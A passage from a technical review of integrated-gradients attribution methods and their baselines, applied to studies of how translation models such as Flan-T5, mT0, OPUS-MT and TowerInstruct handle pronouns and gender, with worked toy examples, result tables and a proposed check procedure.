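Enguehard's results may contain a similar effect. Input-times-gradient has no baseline, so switching from padding to the mask should leave its results unchanged. For BERT on long reviews, its comprehensiveness stayed at about 0.09, but the change in log-probability after masking the top words went from −0.654 to −0.291, probably because this second measure replaced words with whichever token served as the baseline. If so, its values for the two tokens are not comparable, and comprehensiveness is better evidence that the mask helped.

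The planted shortcuts avoid this difficulty because researchers know which tokens matter without deleting any. They are therefore stronger evidence than the deletion tests, although a rule based on an invented token is simpler than the way a translation model combines a pronoun, an occupation and a default gender.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy changes the path instead of the baseline. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue that a straight line from a word to the baseline passes through points far from any real word, where the model's gradients may be unreliable. Their method finds a nearby word, adjusts its embedding so that each number lies between those at the start and end of the path, and repeats the search from that word. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average distance between points on the path and the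 nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

But the baseline seems to matter more than the path. Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask instead, ordinary IG had higher comprehensiveness than discretized IG in all nine combinations.

Sinha Roy and Kundu proposed a version that spaces the points evenly and uses the mask as its baseline. They report better results than ordinary IG, but their figures for IG on short film reviews are identical to those Sanyal and Ren got with padding as the baseline, so the gain may come from the mask. In Enguehard's experiments, ordinary IG with the mask had higher comprehensiveness than Sinha Roy and Kundu's method in all six combinations that both studies tested, although the samples were not always the same.

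Discretized paths also require a search of the vocabulary and can make the integral less accurate. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. The median gap was 30% to 110% for the original method and 15% to 31% for theirs. The embeddings of "she" and "he" are often close together, so a path that leaves "she" through nearby words could also pass near "he".

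Sequential IG, Enguehard's own method, uses a separate baseline for each word. It masks one word, leaves the rest of the sentence intact and moves only that word along the path. In the toy model, the pronoun starts at (0, 1) and the occupation at (1, 0):

Sequential IG of the pronoun = L(1, 1) − L(0, 1) = 1 − (−3) = 4

Sequential IG of the occupation = L(1, 1) − L(1, 0) = 1 − 2 = −1

Input-times-gradient gave the same scores, which add up to 3 instead of 2. Each sequential IG score accounts for a different change, so the scores don't divide a single change among the words.

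As with the swapped cue, the gradients are unnecessary, because each word's signed total is what occlusion with a mask measures, apart from numerical error and a final rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking. Occlusion needs 26 runs of the model for a 25-word sentence, whereas Sequential IG needs a full IG calculation for every word. Running Sequential IG with BERT on 2,000 long reviews took Enguehard about five days on a single graphics card.

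Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary IG in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations. This is less surprising given that Sequential IG measures the effect of masking words and comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing them. Aghababaei and colleagues found no such improvement except in texts of up to about ten tokens, and Sequential IG took ten times as long as ordinary IG (4.7 seconds per text against 0.45).

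Changing one word at a time also misses cues that duplicate each other. Suppose that a sentence contains both "she" and "her", represented by s and h, and that either is enough to settle the gender:

L(s, h) = −1 + 4(s + h − sh)

L is 3 with both pronouns present and stays at 3 when either one is masked, so sequential IG gives each a score of 0, as if the pronouns had no effect. Ordinary IG, with both pronouns blank in the baseline, gives each a score of 2. Ordinary IG is better suited to sentences with several cues, while sequential IG and occlusion better predict the effect of a single edit.

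The third remedy is to average the scores over many baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version called expected gradients, which draws the baselines from the training data. Averaging reduces the blind spot because an input rarely matches every baseline. The scores then add up to the real output minus the average output at the baselines. If half the baselines in the toy model are blank and half have "he" with "mechanic" kept, the pronoun scores 5.75 and the occupation −0.75. Their sum is 5, which equals the real output of 1 minus the average baseline output of −4.

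Averaging scores across baselines needs more computation for the same accuracy, and the researcher still has to choose which baselines to include. Averaging can also hide differences between them. An average of 5.75 doesn't show that one baseline produced 3.5 and the other 8, so the results should include the separate scores too.

### A check for gendered translation

No study seems to have tested different IG baselines on gendered translation. Attanasio and colleagues don't say which baseline they used, so readers can't tell what they compared the source with to get their pronoun scores. The experiments on classifiers suggest that a different baseline could change the rankings substantially, but they don't show how large the change would be in a translation model.

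A researcher with access to a model's weights could find out as follows:

1. Take WinoMT sentences in pairs that differ only in "he" and "she". For each sentence, find the first target token at which the masculine and feminine translations differ, and keep the prefix before it fixed.
2. Apply IG to the log-ratio of the two forms and add up the signed scores for each source word. Use at least a zero vector, the padding token and the unknown-word token as baselines, plus a mask if the model has one. Leave any instructions, language codes and end markers unchanged.
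3. Add steps until the convergence error is small for every baseline, since some paths may need more steps than others.
4. Record the log-ratio at each baseline, along with the combined probability of the two forms, since the log-ratio means little when that is close to 0.
5. Count how often the pronoun's score has the right sign and is larger in size than the occupation's, first under each baseline and then under all of them.
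6. Run the model on both sentences of each pair and compare their log-ratios for the same two forms after the same prefix. A baseline is suspect if its pronoun scores are no higher in the pairs where the swap has a large effect.

Planted cues would make the test stricter. The researcher could train the model further on sentences in which an invented token decides the gender of the translated occupation, then see which baseline most often ranks that token first. As in the experiment by Bastings and colleagues, the model would have to follow the token almost perfectly on new sentences. Half of those sentences should require a feminine form, so that a model that always chose the masculine form would score no more than 50%.

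If the pronoun outranked the occupation in 85% of sentences with one baseline and 55% with another, the study should report both figures. Reporting only the 85% figure would make the model look more reliant on the pronoun than the evidence supports.

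## Do translation models use the pronoun that settles a person's gender?

Translation models often write the same noun whether the English pronoun is "he" or "she". To study how much the pronoun matters, Attanasio and colleagues used IG to score its contribution to the translated occupation, and Manna and colleagues swapped the pronoun to see whether the translation changed.

### Accuracy and scores for Flan-T5 and mT0

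Attanasio and colleagues had Flan-T5 and mT0 translate the WinoMT sentences from English into Spanish and German. They analysed only the largest versions because the smaller ones translated too poorly. They computed three scores for the occupation noun in each translation: one for the English pronoun, one for the English occupation and one for the first word of the sentence, "The". "The" served as a control because it has no gender.

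In the table, a person is anti-stereotypical if most people in their job are of the other gender.

| Model, language | Person | Accuracy | Pronoun | Occupation | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | Woman, anti-stereotypical | 39.5% | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.192 |
| | Man, anti-stereotypical | 80.0% | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.142 |
| | Woman, stereotypical | 76.4% | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| | Man, stereotypical | 95.0% | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.187 |
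| Flan-T5, German | Woman, anti-stereotypical | 68.1% | 0.254 | 0.145 | 0.244 |
| | Man, anti-stereotypical | 77.1% | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| | Woman, stereotypical | 64.7% | 0.266 | 0.129 | 0.231 |
| | Man, stereotypical | 80.2% | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.218 |
| mT0, Spanish | Woman, anti-stereotypical | 11.5% | 0.201 | 0.132 | 0.240 |
| | Man, anti-stereotypical | 86.0% | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.201 |
| | Woman, stereotypical | 36.6% | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.203 |
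| | Man, stereotypical | 94.3% | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.236 |
| mT0, German | Woman, anti-stereotypical | 21.7% | 0.199 | 0.137 | 0.230 |
| | Man, anti-stereotypical | 86.2% | 0.210 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| | Woman, stereotypical | 38.9% | 0.244 | 0.121 | 0.230 |
| | Man, stereotypical | 91.9% | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.219 |

Both models were more accurate for men. Averaged over the groups, Flan-T5 got the gender right for 83% of men and 62% of women, and mT0 did so for 90% and 27%. Stereotypes explain part of this gap, but mT0 also used masculine forms for most women in jobs that mostly women do. The pronoun and the stereotype both favour the feminine in those cases, so these errors suggest that mT0 defaults to the masculine.

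The group averages don't support Attanasio and colleagues' conclusion that the models ignore the pronoun when they get the gender wrong and rely on it more when they get it right. For both models and both languages, the least accurate group had a higher pronoun score than the most accurate one. With Flan-T5 in German, stereotypical women had the highest pronoun score (0.266) and the lowest accuracy (64.7%), while stereotypical men had the lowest score (0.149) and the highest accuracy (80.2%).

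A masculine default would explain the low scores for men. A model that tends to write *der Mechaniker* regardless of the pronoun can translate a male mechanic correctly without using "he". A correct masculine translation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the pronoun, and a low pronoun score doesn't mean the translation is wrong. In six of the eight comparisons between women and men, the pronoun scored higher for women, as one would expect if only the feminine form requires a cue.

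### A conflict over the sign

To test their conclusion more directly, Attanasio and colleagues compared right and wrong translations within each group, averaged over both models and languages. These are the differences in the pronoun's score:

| Person | Difference |
|---|---|
| Woman, anti-stereotypical | −14.2% |
| Man, anti-stereotypical | +5.0% |
| Woman, stereotypical | −13.8% |
| Man, stereotypical | −2.6% |

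The paper's text states that the pronoun scored about 14% lower when the models translated women's gender incorrectly. But the table's caption defines positive values as a higher score in correct translations. The negative values for women would then mean the opposite, that the pronoun scored lower when the models translated their gender correctly.

The text is more likely to be correct than the caption, because it agrees better with the study's results for neutral pronouns, where feminine translations had higher pronoun scores than masculine ones. The same was true for women and anti-stereotypical men if the text is correct, and the reverse was true if the caption is. This evidence is only indirect, but anyone who has the IG scores, which Attanasio and colleagues planned to release, could settle the question by recalculating the averages.

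Even if the sign were settled, the difference would be small: 14% of the average pronoun score for women, which was about 0.21, is 0.03. In Spanish, the score of the control word "The" varied by more than that between groups, from 0.142 to 0.192 with Flan-T5 and from 0.201 to 0.240 with mT0. It also varied more than the pronoun's score did. The German results are clearer because the pronoun's score varied far more than the control's.

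### Was the pronoun ignored or outweighed?

A model can get a woman's gender wrong even though "she" affected its choice. Suppose that two models translate "the mechanic", with p for "she" and o for the occupation, and that the log-odds of the feminine article are

Model A: −1 − o

Model B: −1 + 2p − 3o

The log-odds are −2 in each model when both words are present, so both models write *el mecánico*. With a blank baseline, IG attributes 0 to the pronoun in model A and 2 in model B. Model A ignores the pronoun. In model B, "she" shifts the log-odds towards the feminine, but the occupation and the default outweigh it. The two models may need different corrections, because A has to learn to use the pronoun, while B already uses it but gives the occupation too much weight.

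The scores from Flan-T5 and mT0 don't fit model A well. The pronoun scored higher than the occupation in 13 of the 16 groups. In one of these, women in anti-stereotypical occupations translated into Spanish by mT0, the pronoun scored 0.201 and the occupation 0.132, but only 11.5% of the translations had the right gender. At face value, the pronoun was strongly involved and the model still usually wrote the masculine form.

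But there are several reasons not to take the scores at face value:

- "The" scored higher than the pronoun in nine of the 16 groups and tied with it in one. It cannot tell a model whether the mechanic is a woman, so a score of this size need not have anything to do with gender.
- The scores are L2 norms, so they don't show which gender the pronoun favoured.
- The scores are for the noun, and the article before it may already have settled the gender.

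The scores also cover only some of the translations. Attanasio and colleagues looked for the occupation noun using a dictionary with one masculine and one feminine form for each job. For "teacher", it listed *maestro* and *maestra* but not *profesor* and *profesora*. They found a match in 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations and 39% of its German ones. For mT0, they found a match in 70% of the Spanish translations and 49% of the German ones. The German scores, which show the clearest differences between groups, come from less than half of the translations.

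The missing translations are not a random sample. In German sentences with a neutral pronoun and no match, Flan-T5 most often used a masculine synonym (34%), and mT0 most often left the occupation in English (36%). The accuracy figures, however, appear to cover all of the roughly 790 sentences in each group, so the accuracy and the scores in one row of the table can describe different sets of translations.

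### What happened with "they"

Attanasio and colleagues also looked at WinoMT's 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that they could pay with cash." They compared the pronoun's median score in masculine and feminine translations:

| Model, language | Masculine translations | Feminine translations | Median score, masculine | Median score, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
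| Flan-T5, Spanish | 39% | 7% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Flan-T5, German | 27% | 11% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| mT0, Spanish | 50% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| mT0, German | 30% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The remaining translations had no match in the dictionary or no gender that the software could identify.

Attanasio and colleagues take the pronoun's lower scores in masculine translations as further evidence that the models overlook it and default to the masculine. But "they" also scores higher in feminine translations, even though it gives no reason to choose a feminine form. A higher score for "she" in feminine translations therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the model used the pronoun's gender.

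The occupations may be affecting the scores. Flan-T5 always made some jobs feminine in Spanish, including nurse and receptionist, and others masculine, including chef and chemist, so the masculine and feminine medians come from different jobs and sentences. The feminine groups are also small, at about 10 to 26 of 240 translations (4% to 11%).

### When "her" becomes *zijn*

A pronoun can have a high score even when the translation gets the gender wrong, as in an example from Sarti and colleagues, who used input-times-gradient, not IG. The multilingual translation model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as *De leraar verliest zijn baan*, with the masculine noun *leraar* and with *zijn* ("his") instead of *haar* ("her").

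For *zijn*, "her" had the highest score of any word in the source or the prefix, at 0.21. The model didn't ignore "her", since it had to translate it as some possessive pronoun. But the score reflects both the choice of a possessive and the choice of its gender, which is the problem that contrastive attribution addresses.

Sarti and colleagues then replaced *leraar* in the translation with *leerkracht*, a gender-neutral word for a teacher, and compared the scores for the correct pronoun *haar* with those for the incorrect *zijn*. With *haar*, the noun in the prefix scored 0.18 higher, while the English pronoun "her" scored 0.10 lower.

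For *leraar*, the first gendered word in the translation, "her" scored 0.09, about the same as "The" (0.08) and "job" (0.08), while "teacher" scored 0.20. The English pronoun thus had no special importance when the model introduced the masculine gender, and *leraar* may then have led the model to choose *zijn*. One sentence isn't enough to show how common this is.

### Swapping the pronoun

Manna and colleagues tested the pronoun without computing any attribution scores. Their measure, minimal pair accuracy (MPA), uses two sentences that differ only in the pronoun:

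- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books."
- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books."

A model passes a pair only if it gets the librarian's gender right in both sentences. In Italian, it has to write *la bibliotecaria* for the first sentence and *il bibliotecario* for the second. MPA is the percentage of pairs that a model passes.

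A model that always follows the stereotype, or always writes the masculine, has an accuracy of 50% but an MPA of 0%. Choosing the gender at random for each sentence would give the same accuracy and an MPA of 25%.

In 2025, Manna and colleagues applied the test to OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, three encoder-decoder models that translate from English into Italian. Their 2026 follow-up added Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct, three decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is the intermediate version, trained further on translations and other text but not yet on instructions.

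The accuracy figures below are averages over the sentences in the pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares, assuming that half of the pairs concern jobs that mostly women do.

| Model | Accuracy | MPA | Pairs passed, women's jobs | Pairs passed, men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 45% | 6.1% | 10% | 2% |
| NLLB-200 | 61% | 30.2% | 42% | 19% |
| mBART | 65% | 38.5% | 48% | 29% |
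| Llama 2 | 52% | 13.1% | 19% | 7% |
| TowerBase | 51% | 12.3% | 19% | 6% |
| TowerInstruct | 63% | 36.7% | 37% | 36% |

OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase did worse than random choice would. They mostly kept the same gender after the swap, and for most jobs that gender was masculine.

The models other than TowerInstruct passed far more pairs about women's jobs than about men's jobs. All three encoder-decoder models switched the librarian's gender correctly, but none of them wrote *la meccanica* for a mechanic called "she". A masculine default would cause this asymmetry. For a librarian, the default favors the masculine form and the stereotype favors the feminine, so the pronoun can decide between them. Both favor the masculine form for a mechanic, so "she" is less likely to change the translation.

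TowerInstruct was the exception, with almost equal results for both kinds of job. Manna and colleagues found that its accuracy for women was 52.0% on the full WinoMT set, compared with 22.6% for TowerBase. Instruction training therefore weakened the default and made the model more responsive to the pronoun, but it also lowered accuracy for men from 78.4% to 72.9%.

### What minimal pairs can and cannot establish

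Swapping the pronoun is an experiment on the model's input, so it gives stronger evidence than a high attribution score. If the pronoun is the only word that differs and the librarian's gender changes in the translation, the pronoun caused the change.

A failed pair is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, model A would fail because it ignores the pronoun, and model B would fail because "he" lowers its log-odds from an already negative value. MPA records only which word the model wrote, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The change in the log-ratio of the two gendered forms would distinguish them, and calculating it requires only the output probabilities.

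Measurement errors also lower MPA, but they don't fully explain Llama 2's low score. The grammatical software detected no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations, and a pair fails if this happens in either sentence. At that rate, these errors could cause at most about 19% of pairs to fail, so Llama 2's true MPA could hardly be above 32%.

The test can also overstate a model's ability, because it checks the gender of only one of the two people. A model that made everyone feminine whenever the sentence contained "she" would pass without linking the pronoun to the right person.

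### Attention to "she" and "he"

Manna and colleagues also used attention in the three encoder-decoder models to measure how much the encoder's representation of the occupation drew on the pronoun. A Transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The sentences had about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word a weight of about 0.08. Manna and colleagues looked for heads that gave the pronoun clearly more weight than this.

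OPUS-MT had one such head, in the second of its six encoder layers. NLLB-200 and mBART, which also had higher MPA, had at least two, in later layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, attention to feminine pronouns was stronger than attention to masculine pronouns and concentrated in fewer heads. In NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones.

The analysis covers only pairs that the models passed, so it doesn't show whether attention to the pronoun was lower when they failed. Most of those pairs also involved jobs stereotyped as women's, so "she" usually agreed with the stereotype and "he" usually contradicted it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the pronoun from that of the job. Manna and colleagues point out this imbalance and caution that attention weights don't establish what caused a translation.

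The follow-up supports that caution. In Llama 2, two heads in layer 15 gave the feminine pronoun average weights of 0.11 and 0.12 when the model wrote the occupation. In TowerBase, the weights were higher, at 0.17 and 0.16, but MPA was slightly lower. The large improvement in MPA came with TowerInstruct, whose weights were hardly higher than TowerBase's, at 0.19 and 0.16. More attention to "she" therefore didn't lead to more correct translations until the model had further training.

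Manna and colleagues also checked the person in each sentence to whom the pronoun did not refer. In the same two heads, attention to "she" was at most 0.04 when the model wrote that person's occupation. This suggests that the heads' attention depends on whom the pronoun refers to, and not just on the presence of "she". Unlike Attanasio and colleagues, Manna and colleagues included the article in their measurements, because it is often the first word to show gender in Italian.

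### Where the evidence agrees

The IG scores and the pronoun swaps come from different models and languages, and no study seems to have applied both to the same translations. Their results still show the same main pattern. Models translate men's gender correctly more often than women's, and masculine translations seem to depend little on the pronoun. Feminine translations usually depend on a stronger cue or on a job that already favours the feminine.

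Speech translation provides separate evidence for this pattern. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* tested words that refer to the speaker, where the cue is the speaker's voice. Masking the highest-scoring parts of the audio changed the gender of 60.8% of feminine words in Spanish but only 19.2% of masculine ones. The results for French (66.7% and 24.9%) and Italian (52.2% and 21.1%) were similar.

The study also replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had no information about the sound. The masculine form then received, on average, 74% to 81% of the two forms' combined probability, depending on the language. The decoder alone favoured the masculine even for words that the full model made feminine. The model therefore needed evidence from the sound to write a feminine form, but often not to write a masculine one.

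The two lines of evidence disagree on whether models ignore the pronoun. Swapping the pronoun often fails to change the translation, but the IG scores suggest that it plays a part even in many of these failures. The scores are too coarse to show which gender the pronoun makes more likely.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models above date from 2023 or earlier. More recent tests still find gender errors but provide less evidence about the pronoun's role. In September 2025, Manna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Italian translations still made a housekeeper feminine when the pronoun was "he" and a farmer masculine (*il contadino*) when it was "she". These are two chosen examples, so they don't give an error rate.

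*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) used WinoMT in a broader comparison of fairness in eight language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer, o4-mini scored 0.81 for translation, Claude 4 scored 0.70, GPT-4.1 scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.57. The three small Llama models scored between 0.16 and 0.36. The larger models scored higher, but these scores are not accuracies, and they don't show how often a model changed its translation when the pronoun changed.

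## Which words matter when the sentence leaves gender open?

The Turkish sentence *O bir teknisyen* can mean "He is a technician" or "She is a technician". *O* refers to people of any gender and *bir* means "a", so if a model writes "he" for a technician and "she" for a nurse, only the occupation can account for the difference. Sarti and colleagues used this sentence pattern to test whether attribution scores also point to the occupation.

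### One Turkish sentence, 49 occupations

They filled the last position with each of 49 occupations, including carpenter, plumber, librarian and nurse, and translated the sentences with an OPUS-MT model. The model used "she" for only five occupations and never used neutral wording. They then used IG, the plain gradient and input-times-gradient to score how much *o* and the occupation each contributed to the choice of English pronoun.

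They expected more stereotyped occupations to get higher scores. To test this, they ranked the occupations by score and compared the ranking with US labour statistics using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of occupation pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. There are 1,176 pairs here. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no relation.

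In the first of two comparisons, the researchers used the model's own translations and ranked the occupations by how far each is from an even split of women and men, whichever gender is in the majority. In the second, they made the model write both "she" and "he", subtracted the results for "she" from those for "he", and compared the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

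| What they ranked | Own translation, against strength of stereotype | "He" minus "she", against percentage of women |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the English pronoun | 0.01 | −0.44* |
| Gradient, occupation | 0.25* | 0.00 |
| Gradient, *o* | −0.16 | 0.23* |
| Input-times-gradient, occupation | 0.22* | −0.01 |
| Input-times-gradient, *o* | −0.11 | 0.22* |
| IG, occupation | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| IG, *o* | −0.08 | 0.11 |

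The clearest result is the −0.44. Ignoring ties, it means that in about 72% of pairs, "he" had a smaller lead over "she" for the occupation with more women. The sentences differ only in the occupation, so this is good evidence that the occupation affects the pronoun, even though the model nearly always writes "he".

The 0.01 in the same row is consistent with this. A strong stereotype makes "he" more likely for a carpenter and less likely for a librarian. When a model writes "he" for almost everyone, these opposite effects can cancel out in a comparison that ignores the direction of the stereotype.

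Sarti and colleagues conclude that the −0.44 figure supports contrastive approaches to gender bias, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues later cited this conclusion to support their own contrastive study. But the figure comes from comparing output probabilities and involves no attribution scores. None of the contrastive scores in the table had a correlation above 0.23.

### Why did the methods disagree?

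The study doesn't establish that IG is worse at this task than the two simpler methods. The occupation's score correlated significantly with stereotype strength for both simpler methods but not for IG, whose correlation was 0.09. With only 49 occupations, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant. The margin of error around IG's correlation is about as large, and the resulting range, from −0.10 to 0.28, includes the results for both other methods.

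The researchers reduced the scores with the L2 norm, which removes the sign, and they seem to have normalised them as well. This may also have hurt IG. In their example with *teknisyen*, which uses IG, "he" was 0.46 more probable than "she". The scores for "he" were 0.115 higher than those for "she" on *o*, 0.069 higher on *bir* and 0.184 lower on *teknisyen*. These differences add up to 0, as they must if the scores always sum to 1.

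Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 90% when the source has no information, 97% when it contains "carpenter" and 15% when it contains "nurse". Signed IG scores for the probability of "he" would add up to 0.07 for the carpenter and −0.75 for the nurse. Taking norms and normalising them instead could give the occupation a score of 0.7 in both sentences, and a reader could no longer tell which occupation changed the pronoun, or by how much.

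Signed scores for the log-ratio of "he" to "she" would have kept it. By completeness, each sentence's scores add up to its log-ratio minus the log-ratio at the baseline. If the baseline gives the same output for all 49 sentences, the totals rank the occupations exactly as the log-ratios do, so they would have the same correlation with the percentage of women. That would leave open how much of each total IG assigns to the occupation and how much to *o* and *bir*. Occupations with more tokens would complicate this slightly, because the blank source would be longer. Sarti and colleagues scored only the first token of such occupations, which for *bilim insanı* ("scientist") is part of the word for "science".

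The simpler methods identify the wrong word if we take their scores at face value. In the second comparison, their significant correlations are for *o*, and their correlations for the occupation are about 0. But *o* is the same word in all 49 sentences, so it cannot explain why the model treats a nurse differently from a carpenter. Its score changes because the gradient at one word depends on the other words in the sentence.

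Even a faithful method might not correlate highly with labour statistics, because the model may have learned associations that don't match US employment. The table shows that whether the occupation looks important can depend on the method, but it doesn't show which method is right. Sarti and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of their software.

### Natural sentences and human judgements

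In the Turkish pattern, the occupation is the only word that could drive the choice of gender. Longer sentences have many such words, as in "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable." Hackenbuchner and colleagues collected 60 natural English sentences like this one, averaging about 20 words. Each mentions a person whose gender the sentence leaves open, such as a writer, a poet or a consumer.

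Their first version, from December 2025, covered only German. The revised version they presented at the LREC conference in May 2026 added Spanish. OPUS-MT used masculine forms for the person in 88.3% of the German translations and 83.3% of the Spanish ones, and feminine forms in 11.6% and 13.3%. Two Spanish translations had a neutral form such as *amante* ("lover").

For each translation, Hackenbuchner and colleagues wrote a version with the opposite gender and found the first token at which the two differed, such as *der* and *die*. They then used Inseq to score each English word with the contrastive gradient norm rather than IG. This score measures how much the difference between the two tokens' probabilities would change if the word's embedding changed slightly. Because it is a norm, it doesn't show which gender the word pushed the model towards.

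They compared the scores with the words people marked in an earlier experiment, where 20 people per sentence marked every word that affected their own idea of the person's gender. This comparison tests whether the scores are plausible to people, not whether they faithfully reflect how the model made its choice.

To make the comparison, they had to decide how high a score must be before a word counts as important. Earlier studies had no agreed threshold, so they tried four rules. For each rule, the table gives the highest percentage of selected words that at least one person had also marked:

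| Rule for selecting words | Settings tried | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring share of the words | 5% to 25% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Single highest-scoring word | None | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Every word above a fixed score | 0.01 to 0.10 | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| Fewest words that cover a given share of the sentence's total score | 5% to 50% | 81.7% | 89.7% |

The top two rows are identical because 5% of a 20-word sentence is one word. The overlap was generally highest when a rule selected very few words. For the rest of their analysis, Hackenbuchner and colleagues used the last rule with a share of 15%, which gave the best average for the two languages (85.1%). It selected 72 of the 1,055 candidate words for German and 67 for Spanish.

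The first version gave a slightly higher peak for German, 83.3%, because it calculated the overlap for each sentence and averaged the results. The revised version pools the words from all sentences, which gives 81.6% at the same setting. If a word counts only when at least two people marked it, the peak drops to 69% for German (68.3% in the first version) and 78% for Spanish.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

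An overlap of over 80% is less impressive than it sounds because, with 20 people marking each sentence, many words will have at least one mark. If each person independently had only a 3.5% chance of marking any given word, 51% of the words would still get at least one mark.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues don't report the overlap that choosing words at random would give, but their results suggest it would be about 50%. When they selected every word with a score of at least 0.01, which probably keeps most of the words in a sentence, the overlap was 53.3% for German and 52.2% for Spanish.

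In German, people had marked the model's top word in 49 of the 60 sentences, whereas a randomly chosen word would match in about 32. The scores therefore partly agree with human judgements, but the match rate of about 80% is only about 30 percentage points above chance.

Even this may be too generous, because the high-scoring words were mostly nouns and verbs close to the person in the sentence, and people may be more likely to mark such words than words like "to" or "with". A rule that always picked the nearest noun or verb, without using the model, might match their choices about as well. Comparing the scores with that rule would show whether the scores contain any information about this model.

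Requiring two marks could make the test more informative, because fewer words would match by chance. In the example with independent marks, only 15% of words would get two or more. Real annotators tend to notice some of the same words, so the true chance level would be higher, and the 69% and 78% are hard to interpret without knowing that level. The annotators' agreement was only fair, at 0.364 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

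The overlap also measures only the share of the model's important words that people marked, so it doesn't fall when the model gives a low score to a word that people marked. For German, people marked about 58 of the 72 selected words. If they marked roughly half of the 1,055 candidates, those 58 are only about a tenth of all the words they marked.

The same word can affect people and the model differently. In 20 of the 60 sentences, most annotators imagined a woman, but the model used a feminine form in only seven of the German translations. The model's choice of gender must therefore have differed from that of most annotators in at least 13 sentences, however much the words that influenced them overlapped.

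### What the researchers removed before counting

Before selecting any words, Hackenbuchner and colleagues removed the word for the person, the end-of-sentence marker, punctuation, and articles and similar words such as "this". They wanted to focus on the context, but each removal affects what the result can show.

The word for the person is the most obvious possible influence on the gender of the translation. The Turkish experiment showed that an occupation alone can change the probability of "he", and the same may be true of "poet" or "consumer". Because the study has no score for this word, its results can be used to rank the context words against each other but not to tell whether the context matters more than the noun. The scores also leave out the masculine default, because it doesn't come from any source word. Up to 88% of translations are masculine, so the default could explain much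 of the output, and the highest-scoring context word might have made little difference.

The first version reports that the end marker was among the highest-scoring tokens. The marker has no gender, so its high score suggests that the method also picks up influences unrelated to gender, as did the high score for "The" in the study by Attanasio and colleagues. Removing the marker also raises the overlap, since no annotator would mark it. The "most important word" is therefore the highest-scoring of the words the researchers kept.

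In one 30-word sentence from the study, a "scotch maker" could "engage more deeply" with a consumer who might otherwise throw the bottle out and never get in touch. The sentence leaves the consumer's gender open. The highest scores went to "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). The scores of all the tokens add up to 1 before the removals, so an even split among the 30 words would give each about 0.033. "Scotch" may be a clue to the consumer's gender, but it has less than 8% of the total, and the influence is spread over the whole sentence.

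Under the last rule, "scotch" and "maker" together made up less than 20% of the remaining total in this sentence, so that total must be above 0.77 and the removed tokens must have had less than 0.23. Their share could be larger in shorter sentences.

Long and rare words may also score too high, because Hackenbuchner and colleagues add up the scores of a word's tokens. The scores are norms, which are never negative, so a word split into three tokens with scores of 0.03 each gets 0.09, more than "scotch". This might explain some of the high-scoring words that no annotator marked, which included the surname "Oreskovich" and two words with an apostrophe that the model couldn't read. The researchers suggest that unusual tokens influence the model more, but they acknowledge that adding up the scores could be a mistake.

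### Nearby nouns and verbs

The types of words that scored highest differed from those that people marked:

| | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 29.2% | 34.3% |
| Verbs | 31.9% | 26.9% |
| One grammatical link from the person | 42% | 43% |
| Two links from the person | 25% | 25% |

Nouns and verbs made up about 61% of the model's high-scoring words in both languages, more than their share of the text. Pronouns, which here always refer to someone else, made up less than 10%. People most often marked proper nouns, followed by adjectives, nouns and verbs.

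Each distance is the number of links between two words in the sentence's grammatical structure. In "business writer", "business" depends directly on "writer", so it is one link away. About two thirds of the high-scoring words were one or two links from the word for the person, again a larger share than such words make up in the text. The words that people marked were spread over greater distances, most often three links.

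Part of this contrast arises because people could mark whole phrases, which the researchers then split into words. The phrase "making fun of me" contributes four words from four different classes, at distances of three to five links. If the model reacted mainly to "fun" and an annotator marked the whole phrase, the model and the annotator would look more different than they are.

Only about half of the high-scoring words were the same for German and Spanish, although the English sentences were identical. This fits the idea that the scores reflect the model's behaviour in a particular language more than a general stereotype in the sentence. But the difference could also be noise, because the rule selects about one word per sentence, and when two words have nearly equal scores, a small change can alter which one is selected.

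The sample is small, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They don't claim that their explanations are faithful, and they didn't test whether changing any of the high-scoring words would change the translated gender. Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues have since released a benchmark of natural English sentences that leave gender open and applied contrastive attribution to part of it in two target languages (*Explaining GAND*, 2026).

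### When the model has instructions to stay neutral

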